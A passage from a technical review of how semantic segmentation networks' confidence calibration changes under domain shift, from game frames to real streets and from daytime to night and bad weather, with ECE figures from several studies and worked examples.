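Even if all these assumptions held, the bound would give little information about adaptation. If the weights describe images, the divergence term is the same before and after adaptation, because training a network doesn't change how often each image occurs. If they describe the network's internal features, alignment can reduce the divergence, but it can also break the covariate-shift assumption by matching target sidewalks to source roads.

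### How unlabelled training raises confidence

The training losses give a more direct prediction, at least for confidence. Vu, Jain and colleagues (2018), in *ADVENT*, minimise this entropy at each target pixel:

E = −(1 / log C) × Σ_c p_c log p_c

where C is the number of classes. Dividing by log C puts the result between 0 and 1.

They start from the observation that a network without adaptation is "over-confident" on source images and "under-confident" on target images, by which they mean that its predictions have low and high entropy. In calibration, the same words mean that confidence is above or below accuracy. If a network's confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.80 on target images while its accuracy falls from 0.95 to 0.65, it has become less certain but also overconfident in the calibration sense.

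Ma, Li and Xiang (2025), in *Decoupled Entropy Minimization*, split the gradient of the entropy into two opposing parts. Together they change the raw score z_i of class i in proportion to

p_i × (z_i − z̄)

where z̄ is the average score weighted by the probabilities. Classes that score above the average go up, and the others go down.

The earlier kerb pixel has scores of 4 for road, 3 for sidewalk and 1 for terrain, so z̄ is 3.64. If we ignore the constant log C, one step of size 1 changes the scores to 4.26, 2.84 and 0.91. The table compares this with a step of the same size on a hard pseudo-label for road, which changes each class's score by the difference between its label value and its current probability.

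| Probability | Road | Sidewalk | Terrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.705 | 0.260 | 0.035 |
| After one entropy step | 0.784 | 0.189 | 0.027 |
| After one pseudo-label step | 0.802 | 0.169 | 0.029 |

Both steps raise the confidence in road by the same amount whether the pixel's true class is road or sidewalk. Actual training changes the network's weights rather than one pixel's scores, and it also applies the source loss, so the table shows only the direction of the change in confidence.

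Entropy minimisation changes a pixel's scores less as its confidence approaches 1. Multiplying the kerb pixel's scores by four, for example, raises its confidence to 0.98 and reduces the change in the road score from 0.26 to 0.07. Entropy minimisation therefore has more effect on doubtful pixels, including misclassified ones whose low confidence might otherwise have exposed the error.

Low entropy also does not show that the network has found the right labels. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) proves that two networks can both have almost zero entropy while disagreeing on any subset of the data. *Label Calibration in Source Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) warns that the entropy loss may produce overconfident predictions when the source data are very different from the target data, as game images are from real driving scenes.

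Training on hard pseudo-labels can make a network overconfident. Suppose a network can't distinguish between ten pixels, seven of them road and three sidewalk. With true labels, the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the network gives road a probability of 0.70, which is also its accuracy. But the network's own pseudo-labels are road for all ten pixels, so the loss is lowest at a probability of 1, while accuracy stays at 0.70.

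Confidence thresholds only partly prevent confirmation bias. A lemma in *CaliMatch* (2025), a paper on training classifiers with few labels, implies that if confidence is off by at most 0.20, up to 30 per cent of pseudo-labels with a confidence of at least 0.90 can be wrong. Each round of training on these wrong labels may let more errors past the threshold. Li and colleagues add that inaccurate target probabilities bias the gradient's direction.

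### Whether accuracy or confidence rises faster

Better features raise accuracy, which counters the effect of this rise in confidence on calibration. If a network is overconfident at every confidence level, adaptation lowers its ECE when accuracy rises by more than mean confidence, as in the earlier invented example. If accuracy in that example had risen only from 0.70 to 0.75, the same increase in confidence would have widened the gap between mean confidence and accuracy from 0.14 to 0.206.

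Fewer errors also limit how large the overall gap can get. If adaptation pushed every confidence in that example to 1, the gap would be 0.12, the share of wrong pixels. That is still below the original 0.14, even though every wrong pixel would have a confidence of 1.

A second version of ADVENT aligns source and target predictions by using a discriminator to make their entropy patterns alike. Better alignment may improve accuracy on target images, but it also raises confidence by giving target predictions the low entropy typical of source images. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes that accuracy usually remains higher on the source than on the target even after adaptation. A network that is calibrated on source images with an accuracy of 0.95 also has a mean confidence of 0.95 on them. If alignment gives it the same mean confidence on target images but an accuracy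 of only 0.85, Afrin and Shihab's lower bound puts its target calibration error at 0.10 or more.

If a network's confidence on target images starts out below its accuracy, entropy minimisation alone could improve its calibration without changing its predicted labels.

In image classification, *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation* (2020) reports that adapted networks gained accuracy "at the expense of" well-calibrated probabilities. That result can't be assumed to hold for street scenes, where the balance between accuracy and confidence may differ. Finding out which rises faster requires measuring both on labelled target images.

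## Measurements of networks trained on synthetic images and tested on real streets

A network trained on video game frames can be almost perfectly calibrated on new frames from the same game but badly calibrated on photographs. Cygert, Wróblewski and colleagues (2021) measured this in *Closer Look at the Uncertainty Estimation in Semantic Segmentation under Distributional Shift* for DeepLabv3+, a convolutional network from 2018. The best networks are now far more accurate, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest. More recent measurements on Transformers show the same problem to a lesser degree.

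### From game frames to photographs

Cygert and colleagues divided GTA5 into 22,466 frames for training and 2,500 for validation. They took networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained them on the GTA5 training frames for 100,000 steps. They tested each network on the GTA5 validation frames and the Cityscapes validation images. The table gives their results for the ResNet-101 encoder, in per cent.

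| Training | GTA5 accuracy | GTA5 ECE | Cityscapes accuracy | Cityscapes ECE | Cityscapes mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.6 | 0.16 | 60.1 | 23.36 | 25.4 |
| With colour jitter | 96.4 | 0.21 | 83.7 | 6.5 | 40.4 |
| With style transfer | 95.9 | 0.21 | 83.9 | 5.06 | 40.0 |

Accuracy here is the share of pixels labeled correctly. With standard training, ECE was almost 150 times higher on Cityscapes than on GTA5. Both tests used the same network, so the whole increase comes from the change of dataset, and the GTA5 result gave no indication of it.

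Both figures in that comparison may be somewhat extreme. Cygert and colleagues don't say how they chose the 2,500 validation frames. If neighbouring frames from the same drive ended up in both the training and validation sets, the ECE of 0.16 per cent understates the calibration error even on images from the game.

The standard network is also unusually weak on Cityscapes. Its mIoU is 25.4, compared with 29.6 for the unadapted network in *Learning from Synthetic Data* (2017) and 37.1 for the unadapted network in the earlier comparison with AdaptSegNet and ADVENT. Its IoU on road is only 29.9, and road fills a large part of most Cityscapes images. An ECE of 23 per cent is therefore probably not typical of networks trained on GTA5, even for that period.

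### How far confidence fell

Cygert and colleagues don't report mean confidence, but their accuracy and ECE figures put bounds on it, because ECE is never smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. On GTA5, the standard network had an accuracy of 96.6 per cent and an ECE of 0.16 points, so its mean confidence was within 0.16 points of 96.6 per cent. On Cityscapes, its accuracy was 60.1 per cent and its ECE 23.36 points, so its mean confidence was at most 83.5 per cent. Mean confidence therefore fell by at least 13 points, while accuracy fell by 36.5.

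So the network became less certain on photographs. *Better than Average* (2026) describes a similar response in HRNet, another convolutional network, which was trained on GTA5. The shift to Cityscapes affected the whole image and made the uncertainty maps more "blurry".

ECE alone doesn't show that the confidence was too high. The best evidence on this comes from Synscapes, a different synthetic street dataset. *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision* (2019) trained DeepLabv3 on 2,975 Synscapes images, tested it on Cityscapes and found clear overconfidence.

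If the GTA5 network was likewise overconfident at every confidence level, its mean confidence on Cityscapes was 83.5 per cent and had fallen by only about a third as much as its accuracy. Its errors must also have had a mean confidence of at least 0.58. Even if every correct pixel had a confidence of 1, the 39.9 per cent of pixels that were wrong would need that much to produce an overall gap of 0.234:

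0.234 / 0.399 = 0.585

The experiment shows that confidence stops matching accuracy when the images change. It can't show how much of the mismatch is due to lost accuracy and how much to confidence that didn't fall with it, because either higher accuracy or lower confidence would have closed the gap.

Another of Cygert and colleagues' tests suggests that lost accuracy doesn't fully explain poor calibration. They trained a network on Cityscapes and tested it on BDD, a set of real driving images that includes night and bad weather. It labelled 83.9 per cent of pixels correctly, the same as the style-transfer network trained on GTA5 and tested on Cityscapes. But its ECE was 9.55 per cent, almost twice the other network's 5.06 per cent.

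The training data and test images both differed in that comparison, so it doesn't identify the cause. A better test would compare the mean confidence of several networks that have the same accuracy on the same target images.

### Colour jitter and style transfer

Cygert and colleagues used colour jitter and style transfer to remove most of the error without training on any Cityscapes images. Colour jitter randomly changes the brightness, contrast and hue of the training frames. Style transfer redraws a frame in the style of a painting, and they applied it to about half the frames during training. Both are meant to make a network depend less on the look of the game.

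Colour jitter reduced ECE on Cityscapes from 23.36 to 6.5 per cent, and style transfer reduced it to 5.06. Neither made much difference on GTA5. Colour jitter may help partly because the game's colours are too strong. *CyCADA* (2017), which adapts networks partly by translating GTA5 frames into the style of Cityscapes, reports that the most obvious change in the translated frames was lower saturation. Cygert and colleagues didn't test the colour changes separately, so this explanation is a guess.

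The improvement in calibration probably came from accuracy, which rose by almost 24 points with either method. Assuming the networks were overconfident at every confidence level, colour jitter raised mean confidence from 83.5 to 90.2 per cent, but it raised accuracy much more. Most of the accuracy gain seems to come from large, common classes. IoU rose from 29.9 to 80.3 on road, from 47.4 to 76.6 on sky and from 48.2 to 83.0 on car.

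Style transfer also had the lower ECE with a second encoder, Xception41, at 4.05 per cent against 7.3 per cent for colour jitter. Its accuracy was higher too, at 86.2 against 82.7 per cent, which would account for much of the difference in ECE. Each figure appears to come from a single training run, so small differences between the two methods may not mean much.

Changing the training frames also improves the accuracy of newer networks. Chattopadhyay and colleagues report that PASTA, a method that perturbs the frequency content of each synthetic frame, raised an unadapted HRDA network from 53.0 to 57.2 mIoU. They don't give that network's calibration error.

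### Averaging several networks

Cygert and colleagues then combined networks into an ensemble by averaging their class probabilities at each pixel. The members of an ensemble usually differ in their random starting weights, but networks trained without ImageNet pretraining performed poorly, so the researchers varied the encoder and the augmentation instead. Three members used colour jitter with different encoders, and two more used style transfer.

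| | GTA5 ECE | Cityscapes accuracy | Cityscapes ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the five members | 0.21 | 83.7 | 6.08 |
| Ensemble of three | 0.81 | 84.7 | 2.45 |
| Ensemble of five | 1.02 | 86.3 | 1.1 |

The paper's abstract reports a reduction in ECE from 4.05 to 1.1 per cent. The 4.05 is for the best single member, Xception41 with style transfer, whereas the standard network had 23.36. Augmentation accounts for most of the drop from 23.36 to 1.1, since the five members individually already averaged 6.08.

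Averaging an ensemble's probabilities lowers confidence wherever its members disagree. Suppose one network gives a pixel probabilities of 0.90 for road and 0.08 for sidewalk, and another gives 0.10 for road and 0.85 for sidewalk. Their confidences average 0.875, but their averaged probabilities are 0.50 for road and 0.465 for sidewalk, so the ensemble's confidence is 0.50. The highest averaged probability cannot exceed the average of the members' highest probabilities.

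On Cityscapes, this correction was in the right direction. The ensemble of five was 2.6 points more accurate than its average member, and its ECE was 5.0 points lower. If the members were overconfident at every confidence level, the accuracy gain explains only about half of the drop in ECE, and the rest must have come from lower confidence.

On GTA5, the same correction made calibration worse. The members were already well calibrated, with a mean confidence of at most 96.5 per cent. The ensemble's mean confidence can't have been higher than that, but its accuracy was 96.7 per cent, so it was underconfident on average. Ensembles don't always worsen calibration on source images. Cygert and colleagues trained five networks on Cityscapes, and averaging their predictions reduced ECE on held-out Cityscapes images from 1.16 to 0.29 per cent.

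The Synscapes experiments produced a similar pattern. ECE on Cityscapes fell sharply as the ensemble grew, then levelled off as the ensemble went from clearly overconfident to slightly underconfident. MC dropout, which averages several runs of one network with some of its units randomly switched off, improved calibration less and left the network somewhat overconfident. In both sets of experiments, averaging reduced confidence by an amount that depended on how much the members disagreed. Checking whether that amount was right for Cityscapes still required Cityscapes labels.

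*ValUES* (2024) also compared ensembles with MC dropout on a shift from GTA5 to Cityscapes, along with other datasets, and found that dropout's calibration was near or above average. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the Synscapes result, because *ValUES* measured calibration after Platt scaling, which fits scores to observed outcomes and could remove much of the overconfidence that an ensemble would otherwise correct. *ValUES* also changed a third of the labels for some classes, including road and sidewalk, to simulate ambiguity, so its networks are a poor guide to ordinary ones trained on GTA5.

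### Confident labels for self-training

Cygert and colleagues wanted better confidence estimates partly to choose better pseudo-labels. At the confidence threshold they set, 0.9, the ensemble labelled 70.1 per cent of pixels with 92.6 per cent accuracy.

A network can have a low ECE and still make many of its errors with high confidence. If those figures also hold for the validation images, the ensemble misclassified about 5.2 per cent of all pixels with a confidence of at least 0.9. These pixels make up more than a third of its errors, even though its ECE was only 1.1 per cent.

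Training the ResNet-101 network with colour jitter for another 25,000 steps raised its mIoU from 40.4 to 41.2 with its own pseudo-labels and to 44.0 with the ensemble's. The paper attributes part of this gain to better calibration, but the ensemble was also more accurate, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

For this final stage, the study reports only mIoU and per-class IoU, not ECE, so it can't show whether adaptation through self-training improved or worsened the networks' calibration. The final figure of 1.1 per cent is for an ensemble that had never trained on Cityscapes images.

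### Stronger designs and the SYNTHIA dataset

Li and colleagues measured unadapted networks of three designs in 2026. They averaged over classes, so their figures aren't comparable with those of Cygert and colleagues. The table gives ECE on Cityscapes in per cent, and NLL for the networks trained on synthetic images.

| Network design | ECE, trained on GTA5 | ECE, trained on SYNTHIA | ECE, trained on Cityscapes | NLL, trained on GTA5 | NLL, trained on SYNTHIA |
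|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV2 | 29.4 | 36.4 | 9.3 | 2.81 | 3.37 |
| DAFormer | 21.0 | 27.1 | 6.3 | 1.72 | 2.47 |
| The design used with MIC | 18.1 | 23.6 | 5.9 | 1.52 | 1.91 |

Calibration improves from one design to the next, whichever synthetic dataset the networks were trained on. DeepLabV2 has a convolutional encoder, while the other two both use the MiT-B5 Transformer encoder. Li and colleagues don't explain why calibration differs between those two, but MIC usually runs on HRDA, whose high-resolution crops may be responsible.

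In all three designs, training on GTA5 gives about three times the ECE of training on Cityscapes. Stronger designs have lower ECE with either training set, so the absolute difference shrinks from 20 points to 12. Li and colleagues don't report the accuracy of the unadapted networks, so it isn't clear how much of this reduction comes from fewer errors and how much from lower confidence.

DeepLabV2 trained on SYNTHIA has an NLL of 3.37, which is worse than the 2.77 (log 16) that a network would get by giving all 16 classes the same probability at every pixel. Very confident errors can raise the NLL this much even when many of the labels are right. The version trained on GTA5 has an NLL of 2.81, only slightly better than the 2.94 that equal probabilities over 19 classes would give.

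All three designs have a higher ECE after training on SYNTHIA than on GTA5. Nobody seems to have tested why, but several reasons are plausible. SYNTHIA has fewer than half as many images as GTA5, and they are smaller, at 1280 by 760 pixels according to *Label-Driven Reconstruction for Domain Adaptation in Semantic Segmentation* (2020). Its randomly placed cameras also produce views that a car's camera would not.

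Part of the difference could come from the scoring, because the SYNTHIA figures cover 16 classes and the GTA5 figures 19. Leaving out three classes can make the average look better or worse, depending on how difficult those classes are. For the strongest design, training on SYNTHIA even gives a better Brier score than training on GTA5 (0.58 against 0.62). The networks trained on Cityscapes have identical scores in both comparisons, which suggests that Li and colleagues didn't recalculate them for 16 classes. The fourfold gap between SYNTHIA and Cityscapes training is therefore only approximate. Training on an equally small set of GTA5 images and scoring the same 16 classes would help separate these explanations.

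### Which errors are confident

Chattopadhyay and colleagues show networks labelling sidewalk as road and fence as wall on Cityscapes with very high confidence. These are the clearest published examples of confident errors, but the networks had already been adapted from GTA5, so the pictures don't establish that unadapted networks make the same errors as confidently.

Cygert and colleagues' scores are consistent with trouble on sidewalks. Colour jitter raised the IoU on road to 80.3, but the IoU was only 28.9 on sidewalk and 22.5 on fence. The standard network did worst on rarer classes, scoring 0 on train, 3.0 on bus and 4.5 on bicycle. *CyCADA* notes that train and bicycle are poorly represented in GTA5, which makes them hard to learn.

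IoU doesn't measure how confident a network was in these errors. Two networks can have the same IoU even if one gives bicycle and motorcycle similar probabilities and the other gives the wrong class a probability near 1. Showing the difference would require the mean confidence of the errors for each pair of true and predicted classes, which none of these studies reports for unadapted networks.

### Foundation models

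Many recent networks for this shift start from vision foundation models, but a search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no calibration measurements for such networks trained on GTA5 or SYNTHIA. The closest studies measure only accuracy. *Causal-Tune* (2025) builds on the foundation model DINOv2, includes GTA5 among its datasets and reports mIoU. *Multi-Granularity Feature Calibration via VFM for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (2025) uses several foundation models with both GTA5 and SYNTHIA. The "calibration" in its title refers to adjusting the networks' internal features. The paper reports IoU and does not test whether confidence matches accuracy.

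Both studies turn the features into labels with Mask2Former, which predicts regions and a class for each instead of classifying every pixel separately. Measuring ECE would therefore require choosing how to combine the region and class scores into a confidence for each pixel, and different choices could give different ECE values.

*A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* (2026) reports ECE for a foundation model, SAM2, but after training on real images. On NYUv2, an indoor dataset, the basic network had the highest accuracy and the best uncertainty scores of the methods compared, but the worst calibration. The researchers advise caution because overall accuracy was low there. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a more accurate foundation-model network will also be better calibrated on real streets.

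## Measurements of daytime networks at night and in bad weather

In the one study that measured both shifts the same way, networks trained on daytime photographs had higher calibration error in bad weather and darkness than networks trained on game frames had on Cityscapes. Nobody seems to know how much of this error comes from night, because the published figures pool night images with fog, rain and snow. Unlike game images, dark photographs have parts that contain too little information for anyone to tell what they show, so it is not obvious how confident a network should be there.

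### Labelling what people cannot see

Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2019) introduced the labelling method for Dark Zurich in *Guided Curriculum Model Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation*. An annotator first looked at the night photograph alone. She marked a region as valid if she could assign it to one of the 19 classes without doubt, or could tell that it belonged to none of them, and marked the rest as invalid. She then labelled the image while consulting a daytime photograph of the same place. If the daytime photograph showed that a black patch was part of a building, she labelled the patch as building but left it marked as invalid.

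The 151 test images contain 272.2 million labelled pixels, and 56.7 million of these, or 21 per cent, are invalid. In 2020, Sakaridis and colleagues added 50 validation images, which raised the totals to 366.8 million labelled pixels and 90.2 million invalid ones. If the test labels stayed the same, 35 per cent of the labelled pixels in the validation images are invalid.

The validation images are therefore probably harder for people to read, and validation and test scores are not directly comparable. For example, *Heuristic Self-Paced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation under Adverse Conditions* (2026) reports 52.8 mIoU on the validation images, while Sakaridis and colleagues reached 42.5 on the test images in 2020.

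The night labels are also a little noisier than those for Cityscapes. Two people labelled the same 20 images and agreed on the class of 93.5 per cent of the labelled pixels, compared with 96 per cent in the Cityscapes check. They agreed on 95 per cent of the invalid marks.

Annotators can label night images much less accurately without a daytime view. Sakaridis and colleagues inspected the 345 labelled night images in BDD and found severe errors in about 70 per cent of them. Annotators had often labelled dark sky as building, so a calibration test would count a network's correct, high-confidence prediction of sky there as a confident error.

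Annotators left a patch unlabelled if they couldn't identify it even with the daytime view, and those pixels don't count towards any score. About 13 per cent of the 313 million pixels in the 1920 by 1080 test images have no label, although some of these show objects outside the 19 classes or lie along uncertain boundaries.

The daytime photograph also can't show people or cars that were there only at night. An annotator couldn't label a pedestrian completely hidden in the dark, so a network could confidently label that spot as road without affecting its score. A calibration test on Dark Zurich would miss this kind of error, which is among the most dangerous for a car.

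### A score that gives credit for withholding a label

Sakaridis and colleagues argue that a network should be less confident on invalid regions than on valid ones. To reward this, they designed the uncertainty-aware intersection over union (UIoU), which lets a network withhold labels. The evaluator picks a confidence threshold θ and replaces every label with a confidence below θ by "invalid". For each class, the evaluator then counts true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN) as for ordinary IoU, but leaves withheld pixels out of all three. Those pixels form two new groups:

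- true invalids (TI), which belong to the class and have no label because the network withheld it, where the annotator also marked the pixel as invalid
- false invalids (FI), which belong to the class and have no label, although the annotator found the pixel valid

The score for the class is

UIoU = (TP + TI) / (TP + TI + FP + FN + FI)

At the lowest threshold, 1/19, the network withholds nothing and UIoU equals the ordinary IoU.

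Suppose ten pixels show road, eight valid and two invalid. The network labels five valid pixels as road with 0.95 confidence and two more with 0.70. It labels the last valid pixel as sidewalk with 0.60 confidence and both invalid pixels as sidewalk with 0.30. It labels nothing else as road. The table gives the UIoU for road at three thresholds.

| Threshold | TP | TI | FP | FN | FI | UIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
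| 1/19 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.50 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.70 |

At a threshold of 0.50, the network withholds its two wrong labels on invalid pixels and scores the same as if it had labelled them correctly. At 0.80, it also withholds two correct labels on valid pixels, which cancels the gain.

Sakaridis and colleagues prove that a class's UIoU is higher than its IoU at some threshold if every invalid pixel has lower confidence than every valid one and at least one of the class's errors is on an invalid pixel.

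But UIoU can also exceed IoU when an image has no invalid pixels. A wrong label lowers the scores of two classes, because it is a false negative for the true class and a false positive for the predicted one. Withholding that label on a valid pixel lowers only the true class's score.

For example, take ten road pixels and ten sidewalk pixels, all valid. The network labels two road pixels as sidewalk with low confidence and everything else correctly with high confidence. The mean IoU is 0.82. If the network withholds the two wrong labels, the mean UIoU is 0.90.

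UIoU also differs from calibration because it uses confidence only to decide which labels to withhold. Rescaling the confidences without reordering the pixels moves the peak UIoU to a different threshold but does not change its value, while ECE could change a great deal.

A change that improves one measure can worsen the other. Suppose a network labels 100 invalid pixels as road with a confidence of 0.95, and 95 of them are road, so its confidence matches its accuracy. If it gave the same labels a confidence of 0.10, it would be badly underconfident, but at a threshold of 0.50 it would withhold all 100 labels and get credit for the five that were wrong.

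### Confidence thresholds on Dark Zurich

Sakaridis and colleagues plotted UIoU against the threshold for four networks on the Dark Zurich test images. One was RefineNet, a convolutional network trained on Cityscapes without adaptation. The other three started from the same network, and each used a different adaptation method: DMAda (2018) and the group's own GCMA (2019) and MGCDA (2020).

| Network | mIoU on Dark Zurich test images |
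|---|---|
| RefineNet, unadapted | 28.5 |
| DMAda | 32.1 |
| GCMA | 42.0 |
| MGCDA | 42.5 |

For all four, the highest UIoU was about 2 to 3 points above the mIoU, so withholding labels helped much less than adaptation did. The unadapted network reached a UIoU of about 31 at its best threshold, far below what either of the newest methods scored with every label kept.

Sakaridis and colleagues take these gains as evidence that the networks were generally less confident on invalid regions than on valid ones. This is plausible, but the gains don't establish it, because withholding wrong labels on valid pixels can also produce them. Comparing mean confidence on valid and invalid pixels would test this more directly.

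The ranking was the same at every threshold, except that GCMA overtook MGCDA at high ones. Sakaridis and colleagues conclude that MGCDA, although slightly more accurate, had relatively low confidence on valid regions. This doesn't mean MGCDA was worse calibrated, because if GCMA was overconfident, MGCDA's lower confidence may have been closer to its accuracy. UIoU doesn't show which network's confidence matched its accuracy better.

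Neither method trains the network on real night photographs. MGCDA uses them only to train an image translator, which redraws labelled Cityscapes images as night scenes. The network then trains on these images together with pseudo-labelled real twilight photographs. Training on the redrawn images alone raised mIoU from 28.5 to 40.2, so most of the gain could come from darker versions of labelled Cityscapes images.

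To correct the twilight pseudo-labels, MGCDA weights the dark and daytime predictions by their confidence. With F for confidence, the dark image's prediction has the weight

F_dark / (F_dark + α × F_day)

α is 0.6 for most pixels. It drops to 0.3 where one prediction shows a moving object, such as a car, and the other gives that class a probability of at most 0.2, because the object may have been in only one of the two images.

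If the daytime confidence is 0.90 and the dark confidence is 0.50, the dark prediction gets a weight of 0.48. If the dark confidence rises to 0.90, the weight rises to 0.63. Overconfidence on dark images would therefore add more of the network's errors to the pseudo-labels, even where the daytime photograph could have corrected them.

The same merging can work while a car is driving if the car has a stored daytime image of the place. In a test of this setup, merging raised MGCDA's accuracy from 42.5 to 44.1 mIoU.

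Adaptation also changed which classes the networks could segment. Sky IoU was 2.0 with ADVENT and 0.4 with DMAda, but 32.1 with GCMA. Sky often fills much of an image, so confidently mislabelling it at night would raise ECE far more than errors on small objects.

### From German streets to India and bad weather

De Jorge and colleagues carried out the broadest calibration study of networks trained on daytime photographs. They tested 17 networks trained on Cityscapes. Six used ResNet encoders, an older convolutional type, ten were Transformers, and one was ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design. The test images came from three sources:

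- Cityscapes cities that the networks had not trained on
- IDD, a set of street images from Hyderabad, Bangalore and their outskirts
- ACDC, with its fog, night, rain and snow

They also tested temperature scaling and other corrections, but the results here are for uncorrected confidence.

ECE was roughly 0.5 to 2 per cent on Cityscapes and 18 to 22 per cent on ACDC. The table gives exact figures for four networks from a side experiment on training settings.

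| Network | Cityscapes mIoU | IDD mIoU | ACDC mIoU | Cityscapes ECE | IDD ECE | ACDC ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-ResNet-50 | 76.4 | 57.5 | 47.5 | 0.67 | 5.18 | 19.47 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 80.4 | 64.1 | 58.8 | 0.77 | 5.53 | 18.95 |
| Segmenter | 76.2 | 62.0 | 63.2 | 0.83 | 4.14 | 18.59 |
| SegFormer-B5 | 80.9 | 62.5 | 59.4 | 1.93 | 6.46 | 21.37 |

De Jorge and colleagues report that mIoU error (100 minus mIoU) grew from Cityscapes to ACDC by a factor of about 2 for recent networks and about 3 for ResNet networks. ECE grew by a factor of about 40 for all of them.

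The factor of 40 compares each network's ECE on ACDC with the lowest ECE that any network had on Cityscapes, not with its own ECE on Cityscapes. Relative to each network's own ECE on Cityscapes, the table shows an increase by a factor of 29 for BiT-ResNet-50, 25 for ConvNeXt-B, 22 for Segmenter and 11 for SegFormer-B5. SegFormer-B5 has the smallest ratio despite having the highest ECE on ACDC, because its ECE on Cityscapes was also the highest.

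In percentage points, the increases are much more alike, at 18 to 19 for all four networks. This is surprising because they lost very different amounts of accuracy. Segmenter and BiT-ResNet-50, for example, started with almost the same mIoU. On ACDC, Segmenter was nearly 16 points more accurate, but its ECE was less than 1 point lower.

If Segmenter also labelled more pixels correctly, it was probably more confident, which would have offset most of the benefit to calibration. De Jorge and colleagues report neither mean confidence nor the share of correct pixels, so this can't be checked.

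Pretraining ConvNeXt-B on the larger version of ImageNet instead of the smaller one raised its mIoU on ACDC from 58.8 to 60.6, but also raised its ECE from 18.95 to 20.07 per cent. Halving the number of training steps for Segmenter and SegFormer-B5 changed their ECE on ACDC by less than 0.25 percentage points.

### Similar mIoU, very different calibration

Segmenter's mIoU was slightly higher on ACDC than on IDD (63.2 against 62.0), but its ECE was more than four times as high on ACDC (18.59 against 4.14 per cent). A drop in mIoU therefore can't explain the poor calibration in bad weather.

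One possible explanation is that the errors cover different amounts of the image. If Segmenter mislabelled small classes in India but large areas of sky and road in the dark, it could have got many more pixels wrong on ACDC at the same mIoU. Another is that its confidence was less accurate on ACDC, even with a similar share of wrong pixels. Comparing pixel accuracy on the two datasets would help separate these explanations.

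If Segmenter was overconfident at every confidence level on ACDC, it must have mislabelled at least 18.6 per cent of pixels, because its ECE can't then exceed its share of errors. The game-trained network with colour jitter in the study by Cygert and colleagues mislabelled only 16.3 per cent on Cityscapes, with an mIoU of 40.4. Large mislabelled regions could account for such a high error rate in Segmenter, but it is also a reason to look for independent measurements of the same networks.

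### Whether confidence still finds the errors

Confidence also became less useful for identifying errors. In the plots by de Jorge and colleagues, PRR is roughly 40–60 on Cityscapes and 25–35 on ACDC. On ACDC, wrong pixels still tended to have lower confidence than correct ones, but withholding the least confident labels would have removed fewer of the errors.

The ResNet networks had the best PRR on Cityscapes, while the recent networks had higher PRR on ACDC. The recent networks were thus better at finding errors under the stronger shift, an advantage that isn't visible in their ECE. Among the ResNet networks, those with higher mIoU on ACDC had lower PRR.

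De Jorge and colleagues then tested whether a network's average confidence over an image could be used to distinguish IDD and ACDC images from Cityscapes images. A small ResNet-18 did this best, and more accurate networks generally did worse. This isn't necessarily a fault, because a network that loses less accuracy in the rain should also lose less confidence, which makes rainy images harder to pick out. It is a fault only if the network's confidence drops by less than its accuracy.

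Mask2Former, which predicts regions and a class for each, had the highest mIoU on all three datasets. De Jorge and colleagues computed each pixel's confidence by combining the class probabilities of all the regions the pixel might belong to. The network was poorly calibrated on Cityscapes, but its ECE rose less than that of other networks as the shift grew stronger. Its PRR was clearly the best on Cityscapes but much worse than that of other networks on ACDC.

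### Giving every class equal weight

Li and colleagues also tested networks trained on Cityscapes, without adaptation, on ACDC, averaging over classes as in their other tests. The table compares the ECE (in per cent) of these networks on ACDC with the group's figures for game-trained networks on Cityscapes. It also gives the ECE of networks trained on ACDC labels, and the NLL and Brier score of the Cityscapes networks on ACDC.

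| Network design | ECE, GTA5 to Cityscapes | ECE, Cityscapes to ACDC | ECE, trained on ACDC | NLL, Cityscapes to ACDC | Brier, Cityscapes to ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV2 | 29.4 | 44.3 | 18.4 | 4.70 | 0.98 |
| DAFormer | 21.0 | 32.7 | 12.6 | 3.32 | 0.74 |
| The design used with MIC | 18.1 | 25.8 | 8.8 | 2.76 | 0.63 |

For every design, ECE is 8 to 15 points higher when the network is trained on Cityscapes and tested on ACDC than when it is trained on GTA5 and tested on Cityscapes. So training on real photographs doesn't guarantee better calibration than training on game frames, though the networks trained on game frames had the advantage of being tested in good light and clear weather.

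On ACDC, the DeepLabV2 network does worse on both NLL and Brier score than assigning equal probability to all 19 classes, which would give 2.94 and 0.95 respectively. DAFormer does worse than this baseline only on NLL. As with the game-trained networks, very confident errors could explain this.

Calibration in bad weather remains difficult even for networks trained on it. ECE for networks trained on ACDC labels is 8.8 to 18.4 per cent, while Li and colleagues report 5.9 to 9.3 per cent for the same designs trained and tested on Cityscapes. The conditions may be responsible, but ACDC also has fewer training images, 1,600 against 2,975 in Cityscapes.

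These class averages are much closer to the figures from de Jorge and colleagues on ACDC than on Cityscapes. For networks with the MiT-B5 encoder, the class-averaged ECE on Cityscapes was three to six times as high as their figures. On ACDC it is 25.8 or 32.7 per cent, at most about 1.5 times the roughly 21 per cent for SegFormer-B5. The two groups used different networks, but the gap should be smaller if the large classes had also lost their calibration.

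### A lower estimate from 2026

*Semantic Prism* (2026) reports much lower calibration error on ACDC. It tested networks trained on Cityscapes, without adaptation, on the 406 ACDC validation images, reduced to 1024 by 512 pixels. ECE was 8.48 per cent for Semantic Prism, a generative segmentation network, 10.61 per cent for SegFormer-B0, and 12.12 per cent for DDPS-B0, which uses a diffusion model.

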